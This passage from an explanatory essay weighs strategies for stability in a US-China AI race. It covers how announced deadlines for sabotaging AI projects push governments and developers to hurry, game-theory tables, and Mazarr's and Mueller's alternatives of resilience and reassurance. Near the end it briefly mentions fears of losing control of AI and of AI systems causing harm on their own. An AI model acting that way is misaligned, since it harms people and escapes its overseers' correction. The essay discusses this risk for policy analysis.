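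A mild first attack also gives the target time to prepare for a worse one. The developer could move its checkpoints and spread its chips over more sites, which would reduce the delay from any later attack. A government that believed it had only one good chance might therefore skip the mild attack. The gradual approach works best when neither side thinks the time for an effective attack is about to run out.

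### What naming a deadline does

A deadline can lead a government to attack before it knows whether it needs to. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. Leaving a dangerous project alone would do the government 100 units of harm, and attacking would do it 30 units whether or not the project was dangerous. The government will know for certain in six months, when an attack would still work.

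| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Never attack | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Attack now | 30 |
| Wait six months and attack only if the project is dangerous | 0.4 × 30 = 12 |

Waiting is best. But if advisers convince the government that an attack will be impossible after next month, it no longer sees waiting as an option, and attacking now looks better than never attacking, even though there is a 60% chance that the project is harmless. The government reaches this decision whether or not the deadline is real. If a claim like Barak's about Iran's "zone of immunity" is wrong, it is therefore dangerous, because it can make an ally or the speaker's own government hurry for no reason.

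In the same example, if the attack could lead to a nuclear war, its expected harm might be far more than 100. The government would then do better never to attack, however little time remained before the deadline.

The target has reasons to hurry too. Israel explained in a 1981 letter that no Israeli government could bomb a reactor once it was hot, which implied that a country building one would be safer after startup. A state that announced a similar deadline for AI would give developers the same incentive. If the deadline was the start of pretraining, a developer might begin before its safety checks were complete. Under such a deadline, Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay would have meant six more weeks in which an attacker thought it could still succeed. A rival that feared an early start would then have to attack sooner, which would give the developer a reason to start even earlier.

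A developer could also choose secrecy. It can't easily hide a gigawatt data center, but it can keep quiet about a training run, a copied file or the amount of research it has handed to AI systems. Naming one of these steps as the deadline would make it more important to detect but also harder, because developers would have a reason to hide it.

A simple game shows another cost. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins by modeling the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. The model finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other. With invented payoffs, one country's results might look like this:

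| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country sabotages | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage earns a country one more point whatever the other country does, but if both sabotage, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Later versions of RAND's model add repeated rounds and preemptive strikes. Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. If one act of sabotage would end cooperation for good, a country that sabotages gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

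This reasoning fails if both countries know which round is the last, because neither has anything to lose by sabotaging the other in that round. Since both expect this, restraint in the round before earns no reward, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. A widely accepted point of no return would give the competition a known last round. Real governments are less calculating than the players in this game, and some would cooperate for a while anyway, but a final deadline would still weaken their reasons to do so.

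### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

If deadlines are so destabilizing, the United States and China could instead try to make attacks less attractive at every stage. Mazarr proposes this as an alternative to MAIM and calls it Resilient Equilibrium. Both countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development and would support the promise with some transparency. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign projects, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its own AI industry by dispersing, concealing and defending it.

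Mazarr argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War. Peace between the nuclear powers rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM would instead make first strikes a normal part of the system. An AI industry that could withstand an attack would again remove some of the incentive to strike first. In the earlier example of a run spread over five sites, destroying one site delayed the run by only 12.5 days, which gives a government little reason to hurry or to risk a war.

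Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further in accepting that a rival might make rapid progress. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however the race develops, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, leaders would have less reason to believe that moving first brings a lasting advantage, a belief that led some of RAND's participants to recommend more aggressive action.

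Reassurance is harder to arrange. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises to be enough. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the rules for its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, but expects it to be reluctant to restrict itself. Inspections would help, but they could expose military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies agree on technical markers to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. These markers might calm some fears about weapons, but they would not show how close a civilian project was to superintelligence.

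In that collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether more time would make the competition safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when each side can misjudge the other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, since a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and with less time to correct a mistake.

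Mueller notes that a country cannot both protect its AI industry as well as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. Under MAIM, data centers would be visible and away from cities, partly so that sabotage remains a usable threat. Mazarr would hide and disperse them, which China might take for preparations to race ahead. His approach also gives up the brake on AI development that attracts some people to MAIM. Someone who fears losing control of AI more than losing to China may prefer that states can still stop each other's projects. Mazarr answers that most of the dangers he expects, such as misuse by terrorists or AI systems that cause harm on their own, will build up gradually and won't go away if one country bombs another's data centers.

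Some protective measures avoid much of this conflict. Backups, spare capacity and better ways of identifying an attacker threaten nobody, and Mueller considers them clearly attractive for the United States. Their main drawback is cost. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure, and Mueller expects them to resist making their operations less efficient to guard against attacks they don't think will happen.
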